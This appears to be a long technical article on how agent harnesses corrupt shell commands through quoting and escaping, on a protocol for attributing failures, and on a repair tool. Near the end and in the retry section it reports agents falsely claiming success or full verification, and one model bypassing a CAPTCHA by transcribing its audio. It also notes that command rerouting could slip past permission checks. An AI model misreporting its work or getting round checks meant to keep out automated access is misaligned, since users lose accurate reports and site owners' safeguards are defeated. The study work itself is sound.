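Li and colleagues created this fault deliberately by leaving out the escaping that a well-designed harness would add. When they escaped each reply before pasting it in, all 448 outcomes matched those on the direct path. But developers can easily make the same mistake. When the replies went through a real SSH connection, the usual way to run commands on another machine, seven of the eight models lost as many tasks as on the nested path, and the eighth differed by one task.

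Checking the command's text would not have caught most of these failures. ShellCheck, a widely used program for finding mistakes in shell scripts, flagged 34.6% of the commands that failed only on the nested path. Most of the others were valid commands that broke when the extra shell parsed them.

### Equal scores can hide different failures

Li and colleagues then collected a second set of replies. This time they told the models that the reply would go between double quotes in another command, but gave no advice on quoting. They ran these replies along both paths too, which gives four success rates for each model:

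| Model | Told direct, ran direct | Told direct, ran nested | Told nested, ran direct | Told nested, ran nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 55.4% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 83.9% | 30.4% |

An ordinary benchmark would normally produce only the first or the last figure, since it runs the model on the path it describes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these two scores suggest that the extra shell hardly matters. The middle columns show that it matters a great deal. The small gap is the sum of two large effects:

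−3.6 = −64.3 + 60.7

The extra shell lowers the original commands' score by 64.3 points. When given information about the shell, the model writes different commands, which recover 60.7 of those points.

At a higher effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2% on both paths, but its commands for the direct path succeeded only 32.1% of the time on the nested path, and those for the nested path succeeded only 48.2% of the time on the direct path. In the constructed example, a model that knows about the extra shell might write `echo \"two words\" > out.txt`. This works on the nested path, but on the direct path it writes the quotation marks to the file. A developer who relied on the equal scores and changed the path without updating the tool's description could break most of the model's commands.

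The path can also change which model scores higher. When each model was told which path it would get, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one fewer task than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the direct path but 18 more on the nested path. Li and colleagues found four other reversals, but each depends on a single task.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 30.4% on the nested path whether or not it was told about the extra shell. Under the definitions used here, most of its failures are harness errors if it was told that its reply would run as written, and model errors if the tool's description included the extra shell. Replaying a command shows that the path affects the result, but assigning the error also requires knowing what the model was told.

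### Recording what arrives without running it

Yang and colleagues needed to find changes in commands that real developers' agents had already run. Rerunning the commands would have been dangerous, because some might delete files or publish code, and unreliable, because the files might have changed since.

Their solution is a witness, a small program or script that reports what a hop received without executing it. The harness starts the shell as usual, and the witness replaces whatever would normally run the command.

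Before Bash runs a command string, it loads the file named in the environment variable `BASH_ENV`. For Bash, the witness is that file, and it reports the command string instead of letting Bash run it. By then, the string has passed through the same wrapper as in the harness. The witness adds nothing to the command's text, so it can't push a long command over a length limit. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds.

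For PowerShell, the witness parses the script without running it and finds the programs that the script would start with fixed arguments. It then starts a probe in place of each program and records the arguments the probe receives. This method leaves out arguments that the script computes while running. For tools with named arguments, the witness records the values that the tool's function receives.

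A harness can also record this information during the original run. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that logs arguments, return values and errors at selected functions inside the harness. This record covers the actual run, while a witness has to reconstruct the delivery afterwards. But a monitor inside the harness would miss quotes that PowerShell drops when it starts another program.

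### One command through the five hops

In a constructed example, an agent on Windows wants to know how many lines of a settings file mention the folder `C:\data`. The file is in JSON, which writes every backslash twice, so the agent has to search for two. It emits this command for Git Bash:

`grep -F 'C:\\data' settings.json | wc -l`

The first program, grep, finds the lines that contain the text, and the second counts them. Bash would keep both backslashes because they are in single quotes, but Git Bash's compatibility layer merges them into one before the command reaches Bash.

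The intended action *a* is to run grep with the arguments `-F`, `C:\\data` and `settings.json`, and to pass its output to the counting program. At each hop, the protocol compares *a* with the received action *r*ᵢ. Only the search text changes:

| Hop *i* | Search text received | Does *r*ᵢ equal *a*? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool serialization | `C:\\data` | Yes |
| 2. Host wrapper | `C:\data` | No |
| 3. Shell parse | `C:\data` | No |
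| 4. Process interface | `C:\data` | No |
| 5. Target parser | `C:\data` | No |

The first "No" is at hop 2, so the actions first diverge there. The later hops also receive the wrong action, but they pass it on correctly. A developer should therefore look for the fault in the host wrapper.

The file contains two backslashes in each place where the search pattern has one, so grep finds no match and the command prints 0. The agent gets no warning and could reasonably conclude that the settings never mention the folder.

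### Why comparing the text isn't enough

Now suppose the model had put the search text in double quotes, as `"C:\\data"`. Inside double quotes, Bash turns two backslashes into one, so the command would search for `C:\data` whether or not the pair had already been merged on the way. The text changes at the second hop but the action doesn't, and the wrong count is a model error because the model used the wrong type of quotes.

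A string comparison would report a harness fault here. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the parser of the program that receives the text. For Bash, they compare the words, the operators that join commands, and any embedded blocks of text. For PowerShell, they compare parse trees, which describe a script's structure, and for other programs, argument lists. The Bash comparison gave a verdict for 99.98% of the 32,259 Bash calls in the company's sessions.

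To test the comparison, two annotators looked at pairs of sent and received texts and judged whether both would have the same effect. They agreed on 115 pairs, and the parser-based comparison matched their judgment on all of them. String comparison wrongly reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs whose meaning had stayed the same.

String comparison was still right about 100 of the 115 pairs, or 87%. But that figure is flattering, because 80 of the pairs really had changed and a method that reports a change most of the time would often be right by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

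κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The annotators labelled 80 pairs as changed and string comparison labelled 95, so the calculation is:

- *p*ₑ = (80/115 × 95/115) + (35/115 × 20/115) ≈ 0.63
- κ = (0.87 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.65

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The parser-based comparison has a κ of 1.00 on these pairs.

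A parser-based comparison could also miss a real change. Yang and colleagues tested for this by making 297 small alterations to commands. Bash executed 262 of the altered commands differently from the originals, and the comparison detected all 262.

### Tracing an error message to its source

The protocol traces an error about parsing or quoting in three steps:

1. It parses the emitted text with the interpreter that was supposed to receive it, without running anything. If the text is invalid, this is a model error.
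2. If the text is valid, it delivers the command again through the witness. If a different action arrives, the path caused the error. The path is also responsible if the error refers to a line beyond the end of the model's text, because the wrapper must have added that line.
3. If the command arrives intact and starts another interpreter, the error belongs to that nested interpreter.

For example, `echo "done` is invalid Bash because it lacks a closing quote, so the first step identifies a model error. The command `python3 -c 'print("done"'` is valid Bash, but the Python code inside it lacks a closing parenthesis. Bash passes the code to Python correctly, Python rejects it, and the protocol labels the error as nested. A nested error can also be a model error, as it is here, because the model wrote the bad code.

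### The test on 102 failures

Yang and colleagues tested this procedure on their 102 labelled failures, 56 of which were caused by the path. They had drawn 117 failures at random from across the protocol's three verdicts, hidden the verdicts from the two annotators, and dropped the 15 failures on which the annotators disagreed.

They compared the protocol with three methods from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which ask a language model to find the mistake in a log:

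- The all-at-once judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step responsible.
- The step-by-step judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- The binary-search judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

These judges were designed for teams of agents working together on a task. On the Who&When dataset, which collects failure logs from 127 such teams, the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and only 14.2% for naming the right step. In the shell-call test, Yang and colleagues counted a verdict against the assistant as a model error and a verdict against a tool as an error on the path.

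| Method | Path errors found, of 56 | Other errors blamed on the path, of 46 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC protocol | 54 | 1 | 0.77 |
| All-at-once judge | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Step-by-step judge | 29 | 20 | 0.04 |
| Binary-search judge | 25 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-coder-plus instead of the witness and parser | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| String comparison instead of the parser | 13 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Error message alone | 56 | 46 | 0.00 |

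The all-at-once judge blamed the model in 97 cases and never blamed the path. The step-by-step judge found 29 of the 56 path errors (52%), but it also blamed the path for 43% of the others, so its verdict is almost useless for telling them apart. The method in the last row blames the path for every parse error, so it finds all 56 path errors but doesn't separate them from the others.

The protocol found 54 of 56 path errors with one false attribution. Its κ is only 0.77 because it covers all three labels, so disagreements about whether an error came from the model's command or from a nested interpreter also lower it. If the only question is whether the path caused the error, the same counts give a κ of about 0.94, which is more relevant for finding harness faults.

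### The judges never saw what arrived

This was not a fair test of how well language models can diagnose failures, because the protocol used evidence from the witness, while the judges had only the log up to the failed call. The judges' prompts were also written to identify which agent was at fault, not to check the software between an agent and its tools. A judge with information about Git Bash's limit on long commands might have identified it as a possible cause when a complete command produced an error about an unclosed quote.

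Still, it was a fair test of a common practice, since developers often ask a model to read a failed run and explain it. The result suggests that the explanations they get will mostly be about the model's mistakes. The judges all ran on Qwen2.5-72B, which is dated. Zhang and colleagues found that two reasoning models, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, weren't consistently better than GPT-4o on the original task, but those models are old too.

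The 115 text pairs allow a fairer comparison, because Qwen3-coder-plus read both the sent and the received text. It reached a κ of 0.65, the same as string comparison, and also reported a change in 15 of the 35 unchanged pairs. So a model that sees both texts can do much better than chance, but a parser is still more reliable and uses fewer tokens. The step-by-step and binary-search judges used about 40,000 tokens per failure, while the protocol used none.

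The missing experiment is to give a current model the witness's record for the 102 failures. This would show how much of the protocol's advantage comes from seeing what arrived and how much from using the parser. Most of the advantage probably comes from seeing what arrived, because reasoning can't recover a backslash that disappeared without leaving a trace in the log.

The test set also favours the protocol somewhat. The 15 failures the annotators disagreed on were probably harder than the rest. For 13 items across the failures and text pairs, Yang and colleagues also replaced the human label with evidence from running the code. That probably made the labels more accurate, but the reference is no longer purely an independent human judgment.

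### Faults placed at known hops

Injecting faults avoids the problem of uncertain labels, because the testers know where each fault is. Yang and colleagues started with a Windows path that delivered 24 test values correctly. They then introduced seven faults, one at a time, each at one of the five hops, and ran all 24 values with each fault, for a total of 168 runs.

In 138 runs, the fault didn't change the value that arrived. For instance, a fault that removes double quotes can't affect a value that has none. The protocol raised no false alarms in these runs. In the other 30 runs, the value changed, and the protocol identified the correct hop every time.

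These results are strong evidence that the protocol can locate a single fault, but the 30 cases are unevenly spread. Thirteen involve the target program's parser, eight involve the host wrapper, and three involve each of the other hops. No case had two faults on the same path, though real paths sometimes do.

### A second path finds only the faults it avoids

A replay along a second path, as in *QuoteBench*, is simpler than placing a witness at every hop. Yang and colleagues tested how much a replay would miss, using their own set of paired tasks, IEC-Bench. The two versions in each pair differ only in one piece of text, which a faulty path would change in one version but not in the other. A pair counts as lost if the agent passes the version with the harmless text and fails the other.

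In 137 lost pairs, the recorded actions succeeded when Yang and colleagues repaired only the hops that the protocol had named. They treat these as losses caused by the path. They then sent the recorded actions through a temporary file instead, as in *QuoteBench*, and counted how many of the losses this revealed:

| How the harness starts the shell | Where the command changes | Losses caused by the path | Losses the replay found |
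|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Bash tool | Host wrapper | 20 | 20 |
| PowerShell, command passed as one argument | Process interface | 48 | 0 |
| PowerShell, command appended to the launch line | Host wrapper, then process interface | 69 | 31 |
| Total | | 137 | 51 |

The temporary file avoids the host wrapper, so the replay finds every loss that comes from the wrapper alone. But PowerShell still starts the target program and drops the same quotes in both runs, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. Comparing two robot programs that share a faulty simulator can miss the simulator's fault for the same reason.

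The 69 losses in the third row involve two faults. Avoiding the wrapper fixed 31 of them. The other 38 commands got past the wrapper and then failed at the process interface. A developer who fixed only the wrapper would still see those 38 failures and might wrongly conclude that the wrapper was never the problem.

*QuoteBench* was built for Bash and explicitly leaves out PowerShell, so finding 51 of 137 losses (37%) isn't a failure at its own task. The definition of a path-caused loss also favours the protocol, because it relies on repairs at the hops that the protocol had named. A tester who suspected the process interface could find the 48 missing losses by choosing a second path that avoids it, but they would have to suspect that hop in advance.

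The replay never falsely indicated a path fault in the 187 lost pairs where no call had changed, so it is a good first check. If a command fails on the normal path but works on the second, the developer has found a real fault. If it fails on both, the fault may lie in the command or in a hop that the two paths share.

Asking the model to act again is a poor substitute for replaying its command. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for finding the step that caused a failure by rerunning the agent from a chosen step and measuring how the outcome changes. Yang and colleagues tried it with eight reruns per step on lost pairs in which the agent had only a shell tool. At least one rerun succeeded in 12 of the 67 pairs with a changed call, compared with 29 of the 53 without one. When the model writes the same correct command again, the path damages it again, and when it happens to choose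 wording that survives, the rerun's success makes the original command look like the mistake.

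## Shell commands: effects on scores, and repair

A changed command lowers a benchmark score only if it causes an agent to fail a task. Yang and colleagues ran IEC-Bench along six execution paths to measure this.

### Tasks that differ in one piece of text

IEC-Bench contains:

- 67 pairs of tasks whose two versions differ in one literal, a fixed piece of text such as a file name, and in the data built from it.
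- 135 chains of three to seven dependent calls, taken from ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step questions. The agent passes the result of one call to the next, so an early change can spoil the answer even if every later call arrives intact.
- 46 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, each set up on both Linux and Windows.
- Ten programs that run over several lines.

Yang and colleagues modelled the awkward text on changes they had seen in real sessions. The faults are therefore realistic, but one version of every pair contains a trigger by design, so losses on the pairs don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work.

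| Path | Role or user |
|---|---|
| JSON arguments passed directly to the tool | Reference without a shell |
| Git Bash, reading the command from a file | Control, which changes no calls |
| Git Bash, as Claude Code starts it | Claude Code |
| cmd.exe | Qwen Code |
| PowerShell 5.1, command passed as one argument | Codex, DeepSeek Harness |
| PowerShell 5.1, command appended to the launch line | Aider |

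Nearly all the changed calls in the chains occurred on the two PowerShell paths. On the one-argument path, 16 to 71 of the 135 chains contained a changed call, depending on the model. On the appended path, 128 to 133 did.

Spaces explain most of this difference. Suppose an agent runs `python lookup.py --name "Marie Curie"`. On the appended path, powershell.exe strips the double quotes when it reads its own launch line, so the lookup program receives `Marie` as the name and `Curie` as an extra argument. On the one-argument path, the quotes survive this stage, and PowerShell 5.1 keeps a value with a plain space together when it starts Python, though it still damages some values, such as those that contain quotation marks. On the appended path, 737 of qwen3-coder-plus's 1,165 calls changed, 662 of them at a value with a space.

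### A lead that disappeared and came back

The chains produced a change in ranking between two of the four models tested, Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes-3, a model based on Llama 3.1 70B:

| Path | Qwen2.5-72B's lead over Hermes-3, in chains |
|---|---|
| Direct JSON calls | 29 |
| Git Bash control | 4 or 5 |
| PowerShell, one argument | −2 |
| PowerShell, one argument, after repair | 5 |
| PowerShell, appended | −3 |
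| PowerShell, appended, after repair | 4 |

Qwen2.5-72B went from 29 chains ahead with JSON calls to 2 behind on the one-argument path. Yang and colleagues conclude that the path removes the model's lead, but about 24 chains of that 31-chain shift came from the switch to shell commands, and only about 7 from changed calls. On the control path, where every command arrives intact, the three Qwen models answered 6 to 26 fewer chains than with JSON calls, while Hermes-3 lost none. The Qwen models were apparently worse at writing commands than at filling in named values.

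The remaining leads are also too small to be reliable. The usual test for two models on the same tasks counts only the chains that exactly one of them answered. A lead of five is strongest if Qwen2.5-72B answered five chains that Hermes-3 missed and missed none that Hermes-3 answered. Even then, the probability of a five-to-zero split in either direction by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%.

The evidence for a loss in absolute scores is much stronger. For the two Qwen2.5 models together, the repair gained 30 chains and lost 1 on the one-argument path, and gained 46 and lost 1 on the appended path.

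Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes-3 are older open-weight models, so these results don't show how much the same faults would affect a frontier model's score. A stronger model may recover from more errors, but a faulty path changes its correct commands in the same way.

Damage to the task instructions on Windows caused a larger loss. When Yang and colleagues passed the 46 Terminal-Bench instructions to Qwen Code as a command-line argument, 33 were cut off at the first line break, 3 lost all their double quotes, and 5 exceeded cmd.exe's length limit. They ran ten of the tasks with an agent, and every run scored zero. With the instructions in a file, Qwen Code passed 6 of 30 runs on Windows and 7 of 30 on Linux. Comparing emitted calls with executed actions would miss this fault, because the damage occurs before the model makes its first call.

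### What agents do after a changed call

A misleading error often prompts an agent to rewrite a command that was already correct. Yang and colleagues asked 15 models from four vendors to repair a program and run its test file, named `test_app (v2) & more.py`. Thirteen of the models put the name in quotes, as PowerShell requires, but the appended path removed the quotes and PowerShell rejected the ampersand. The other two models left the quotes out, which is a model error. The first command failed in all 45 runs, which took two to seven steps each. Models used a median of 1.8 times as many tokens under PowerShell 5.1 as on Linux.

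The same 13 models also had to make a Git commit with quotation marks in the message. All of them wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs stored the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway. Git accepts a message that has lost its quotes, so an agent that doesn't read the stored message back can easily miss the change.

On IEC-Bench, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs (70.1%) as completed. The failed runs came from the multi-line programs and the task versions with awkward text, and some failed for reasons unrelated to the path. Without a comparable rate for ordinary failures, this figure can't show whether a changed call makes a false report more likely.

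The company's sessions better represent agents in daily use. Of the 306 parse errors that the path caused, the agents recovered from 162 by retrying, in two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retrying and didn't retry the other 114. Each call that eventually succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as one clean request. An agent that doesn't retry a call may still finish the job another way, so the 144 unrecovered calls can't be counted as 144 failed tasks.

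### The token cost of a passed task

Yang and colleagues calculate tokens per passed task by dividing the tokens used on all tasks by the number of tasks passed. Across their repair tests, this figure was 2.4 times as high on the original path as on the repaired one. For chains on the appended path, the ratio was 12.3.

The unrepaired runs used 12.3 times as many tokens per passed chain, mainly because so few of their chains passed. Three models together passed 9 of 405 chains on the original path and 74 on the repaired one, or 8.2 times as many. Dividing 12.3 by 8.2 gives 1.5, so the unrepaired runs used only about 1.5 times as many tokens in total.

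On Claude Code's Bash path, the number of paired tasks passed rose only from 109 to 125 out of 201, but the cost ratio was 4.0. Most of that cost came from longer runs. A benchmark that reports only success rates would therefore not show most of the harm on this path.

### INTACT: sending a command past the faulty hop

INTACT, Yang and colleagues' repair tool, acts on the hop that their protocol has identified. Adding more quotes or backslashes is an unreliable fix for lost quotes because the next program on the path parses those too. In their tests with faults at known hops, requoting every argument restored only 3 of 30 changed calls.

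INTACT instead uses a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse, such as a file, standard input or encoded text. If no channel can carry the command, INTACT rejects the call and reports to the agent what didn't run and why. In the same 30 cases, it restored the 17 calls that changed before they reached the target program's parser and rejected the 13 that changed there.

For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT saves the command in a file and gives the wrapper a short instruction to source it, so Bash runs the command in the same shell process. A search for `C:\\data` keeps both backslashes because the wrapper can't merge them inside the file. The working folder, environment settings and exit status are the same as if the command had run directly.

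The appended PowerShell path needs two repairs, because it can damage a command at both the host wrapper and the process interface. In a constructed example, the agent emits `git commit -m 'Fix "save" button'`:

1. INTACT adds backslashes for Git's parser, giving `git commit -m 'Fix \"save\" button'`. PowerShell 5.1 writes the message onto Git's command line as `"Fix \"save\" button"`, and Git reads each `\"` as a literal quotation mark.
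2. INTACT encodes the whole command in Base64, which represents any data with letters, digits and three symbols. It passes the result with the option `-EncodedCommand` instead of `-Command`. Microsoft's *about PowerShell exe* describes this option as a way to submit commands with complex quotation marks, and requires the text to be in UTF-16LE before encoding. For example, `"hi"` becomes `IgBoAGkAIgA=`, which contains no quotes or spaces for the launch line to lose.

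Working through the parsing rules shows why neither repair is enough:

| Repair | Message in the script that PowerShell parses | Message that Git stores |
|---|---|---|
| None | `'Fix save button'` | `Fix save button` |
| Backslashes only | `'Fix "save" button'` | `Fix save button` |
| Encoding only | `'Fix "save" button'` | `Fix save button` |
| Backslashes, then encoding | `'Fix \"save\" button'` | `Fix "save" button` |

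If the quotes are only escaped with backslashes, powershell.exe removes the backslashes when it parses its own command line, leaving the quotes unprotected when it starts Git. Encoding alone gets the quotes to PowerShell intact, but they are still lost when PowerShell starts Git.

Yang and colleagues measure each way of starting a shell once, so INTACT doesn't have to test each call. Their Claude Code extension reroutes any Bash command that is longer than 200 characters or contains a heredoc or a pair of backslashes. In the company's sessions, it rerouted 3,577 calls, including all 227 that would otherwise have changed. The rest would have arrived intact without rerouting, but rerouting took only about 4 milliseconds per call. A version for Codex and three other harnesses takes about 0.4 seconds.

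### Repair replay as a causal test

When an agent is rerun after a repair, it may succeed only because the model wrote a different command the second time. Repair replay avoids this problem by reusing the recorded actions. Yang and colleagues repeat the file edits and commands from a failed run in a fresh sandbox, with only the named hop repaired, and check the final state. No model is involved, so if the task now passes, the repair must be the reason.

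They applied this to 360 lost pairs whose failures recurred when they replayed the actions on the original path:

| Lost pairs | Number | Recovered by the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed call, Claude Code's Bash path | 22 | 20 |
| Changed call, PowerShell one-argument path | 70 | 48 |
| Changed call, PowerShell appended path | 81 | 69 |
| All with a changed call | 173 | 137 |
| No changed call | 187 | 0 |

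The repair recovered 79.2% of the losses with a changed call, which is strong evidence that the path caused those 137 failures, and not merely that changed calls tend to occur in difficult tasks. The zero in the last row is expected, since a repair has nothing to correct when every command already arrives intact, but it also shows that INTACT doesn't fix the model's mistakes by accident.

Of the 36 pairs that the repair didn't recover, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and 2 used a construct that INTACT can't handle. In the other 12, the agent had given up after a misleading error. The path may well have caused those failures too, but the recorded actions stop too early to complete the task, so 137 is probably an undercount.

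On the appended path, the two repairs together recovered all 69 pairs. The wrapper repair alone recovered 31, and the process-interface repair alone recovered none. A developer who made the process-interface repair first would see no improvement and might undo it, even though 38 of the pairs need it.

### Descriptions, feedback and retries

Changing a harness takes work, so it would be convenient if models could cope with a faulty path on their own. Yang and colleagues tested several ways of helping them, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Hermes-3. The table shows how many tasks the three models passed in total, with one attempt each:

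| Path and tasks | No repair | Path described | Structured feedback | Temporary file | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell one-argument, 201 paired tasks | 104 | 85 | 101 | 103 | 129 |
| PowerShell one-argument, 405 chains | 35 | 35 | 45 | 39 | 74 |
| PowerShell appended, 201 paired tasks | 26 | 25 | 23 | 103 | 127 |
| PowerShell appended, 405 chains | 9 | 5 | 8 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude Code's Bash, 201 paired tasks | 109 | 112 | 104 | 125 | 125 |
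| Typed into Bash on Linux, 90 paired tasks | 74 | 79 | 79 | Not tested | 86 |

The temporary file is the closest competitor to INTACT, and on Claude Code's Bash path the two methods are the same. On the appended path, the temporary file recovers only part of the loss because it doesn't repair the process interface.

Giving the models a description of the path barely helped, and it hurt one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which fell from 50 pairs to 36. With the description, it began joining commands with `&&`, which PowerShell 5.1 rejects, in all 15 pairs that involved a regular expression.

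Yang and colleagues' conclusion that an agent can't repair the path from inside is too general. In *QuoteBench*, six of the eight newer models tested recovered 30 to 61 percentage points when told about an extra shell. That path was simpler, with one extra Bash parser, but the results suggest that a capable model can adapt when it knows what will happen to its command.

The structured feedback comes from Gupta and colleagues, whose harness returns the command, its status, exit code, output and error text after every shell call. The feedback made little difference here, apart from a modest gain on one set of chains. That isn't surprising, since none of these fields records what the target program received.

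Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models that missing information, by returning the command as sent and as received and naming the hop that had changed it. The two Qwen2.5 models still answered only 7 and 12 chains on the one-argument path, and 0 and 3 on the appended path, which was no significant improvement. A model that knows quotes have disappeared still has to find a form of the command that survives. A current model might manage this more often, but these tests didn't include one.

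Retrying helped more. Reflexion is a published method in which a model writes down what went wrong and then tries again. With up to ten attempts, it raised the number of chains passed on the one-argument path from 35 to 81, slightly more than INTACT's 74 with a single attempt. When INTACT also had ten attempts, it passed 155. On the appended path, Reflexion used hundreds of retries to gain between 11% and 55% of what INTACT gained in one attempt. Both methods also had help that an agent in ordinary use rarely has, because the benchmark's own checker reported whether each attempt had passed. Without such a checker, an agent may see no reason to retry after a silent change.

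### Calls that can only be refused, and permission rules

No channel can carry a multi-line command to cmd.exe, so INTACT refuses these commands, which accounted for 54 refused calls in the tests. Refusing is better than running an empty program and reporting success, because the agent learns why the command can't run and can write the script to a file instead. But the task remains undone until the agent finds a workaround like this.

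The repairs also depend on the PowerShell version. INTACT's backslashes suit version 5.1 but could damage commands in version 7.3, where a new setting controls how arguments are passed, according to Microsoft's *PowerShell 7.3 General Availability*. Developers therefore have to measure the path again whenever the shell changes or the harness starts it differently.

Rewriting commands can also interfere with safety checks. Suppose a team lets its agent source files freely but requires approval for `git push`. If INTACT moves the push into a file before the harness applies its permission rules, the harness checks only the command to source the file and allows it. If the command is Base64-encoded, a person couldn't read it from the launch line either. Yang and colleagues therefore require the harness to apply its permission rules to the original call, as their Claude Code extension does. The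 extension also keeps the first line of the original command as a comment in the transcript, but anyone reviewing a longer script needs the full text.

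## Failures that remain when actions arrive unchanged

A harness can deliver every call correctly and still cause a task to fail. It may stop the run too early, give the model a misleading account of what has happened, or never return a result. Comparing intended and executed actions can't detect these faults because it only checks whether each action arrived unchanged.

### One hung command under two harnesses

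In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on the same tasks and compared the results. One task, from the general terminal-use benchmark TUA-Bench, was to move a text box in an image to the left. Kimi K3 wrote a script for the image editor GIMP and piped it into the program, but left out the closing command `(gimp-quit 0)`, without which GIMP waits indefinitely for more input.

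Kimi made this mistake under two harnesses. Under PI, an open-source agent toolkit, the mistake came in its first GIMP call. PI's shell has no default time limit and Kimi didn't set one, so the call never returned. The run ended at its 40-minute deadline with no output file.

Under openJiuwen, an agent framework, two GIMP attempts crashed and returned errors, and Kimi then simplified its script. The next attempt hung, but the shell returned a timeout after 300 seconds. Kimi worked out that the script lacked the quit command, found that GIMP had already written the image, and checked it pixel by pixel. The run passed in 11 minutes.

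GIMP ran the command as written both times, so the missing quit command was a model error. The same error led to a score of 0 under PI and 1 under openJiuwen. Li and colleagues rightly argue that the PI run isn't evidence that Kimi can't recover from a hang, because Kimi received no sign of it. They acknowledge that the openJiuwen run was partly lucky, since the hung call had already produced the image.

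A rerun could show how much the missing time limit mattered. A tester would restore the PI run to the moment before the GIMP call, repeat the recorded call with a 300-second limit, and let Kimi continue. The tester might do this ten times. Kimi would still have about half an hour to fix the script. A record of the running processes could also show whether GIMP was waiting for input or still working.

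PI's design has advantages for some models. A 300-second limit can kill a long compilation that would have succeeded, and a model that sets its own limits doesn't need a default. GPT-6 Astra set explicit limits on 56–67% of its shell calls under PI and got its best scores there on two of the study's three benchmarks. But on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, 34 of PI's 915 runs got stuck on a final command that never returned.

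### When a model and a harness fit badly

The clearest mismatch in the study is between Kimi and OpenHands' file editor. Kimi repeatedly left out an argument that the editor requires. OpenHands stops a run when the agent keeps sending the same failing action, and this rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi's incomplete edits. Only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one run, Kimi designed a repair to a payments program, then sent the same incomplete edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen.

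Kimi made a model error by leaving out a required argument, and OpenHands didn't alter the call. But Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. A better call or a different tool design could have prevented the failure, so neither the model nor the scaffold deserves all the blame. To find the most useful repair, a tester could restart Kimi just after the incomplete edit, once with a clearer error message and once with separate tools.

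Bad fits can also change how two models compare. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 with OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. With PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. The change in Claude's lead is:

(36 − 31) − (19 − 38) = 24 tasks

Li and colleagues ran each task once, so Claude's five-task lead with OpenHands could easily be chance. A shift of 24 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance. Claude did well in other harnesses and PI worked well with GPT, so the low score of 19 comes from pairing Claude with PI. The study doesn't isolate the cause, because the harnesses differ in their tools, time limits and handling of long conversations. Changing one of these at a time in PI, with several runs per task, would narrow down the cause.

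Interrupted replies may also cause such gaps. Kimi solved 7 of the 63 tasks under PI and 18 under openJiuwen, but errors in the provider's connection cut off replies in 25 of its PI runs. Li and colleagues count these runs as failures and attribute them to the harness's lack of resilience. Rerunning those 25 tasks with automatic retries would show how much of the gap the interruptions explain.

A harness can also raise a score by sending a prompt the user might not want. On the same task under three harnesses, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and each time it stopped and asked the user to solve it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of 0. The openJiuwen harness twice prompted the model to continue working. The model then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test, and completed the task for a score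 of 1. The model chose to bypass the check, but only after the harness had rejected its request for help. A log that labels each message as coming from the user or the harness would show that the harness sent the prompts to continue.

Useful feedback doesn't prevent every failure. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks under openJiuwen. It ended 35 of them with a final report, and in all 35 it claimed to have verified every requirement. One task was to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference. The agent compared frame 40 from its design with frame 60 from its own model of the console, found no difference, and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

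The openJiuwen harness had prompted Kimi to check its work again, but Kimi used the same faulty comparison for seven more turns. With DeepSeek Harness, Kimi removed the remaining defect and passed. The failure under openJiuwen looks mainly like a model error. The best evidence for this is the stored test script, because a reviewer can see exactly which frames it compared. One run per harness isn't enough to tell whether DeepSeek Harness made the better decision more likely.

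### What 255 bug reports show

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for failures that depend on both a particular model response and the way the harness handles it. They searched the public bug trackers of Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They narrowed the reports as follows:

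| Selection step | Reports left |
|---|---|
| All issues opened up to April 2026 | 32,373 |
| Reports of bugs | 18,161 |
| Bugs whose reproduction steps include a model call | 11,288 |
| Reports with enough discussion to analyse | 3,037 |
| Bugs that depend on a specific model response | 255 |

The 255 reports are 8.4% of the 3,037 that two annotators examined. This percentage doesn't measure the share of all agent failures with this type of cause, because users are more likely to report a crash than a wrong answer, which they may not notice. The annotators divided most of the reports between them, so only one person made the initial judgement on each of those.

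Chen and colleagues sorted the 255 bugs by what the user saw:

| Symptom | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | Codex shortened a long conversation, and the agent forgot its earlier edits |
| Crash | 71 | LangChain couldn't parse a conversational reply and raised an exception |
| Error message in place of output | 34 | CrewAI ran a tool without a required argument and displayed a raw Python error |
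| Retry loop | 33 | A model using Gemini-CLI kept trying to replace text that wasn't in the file |
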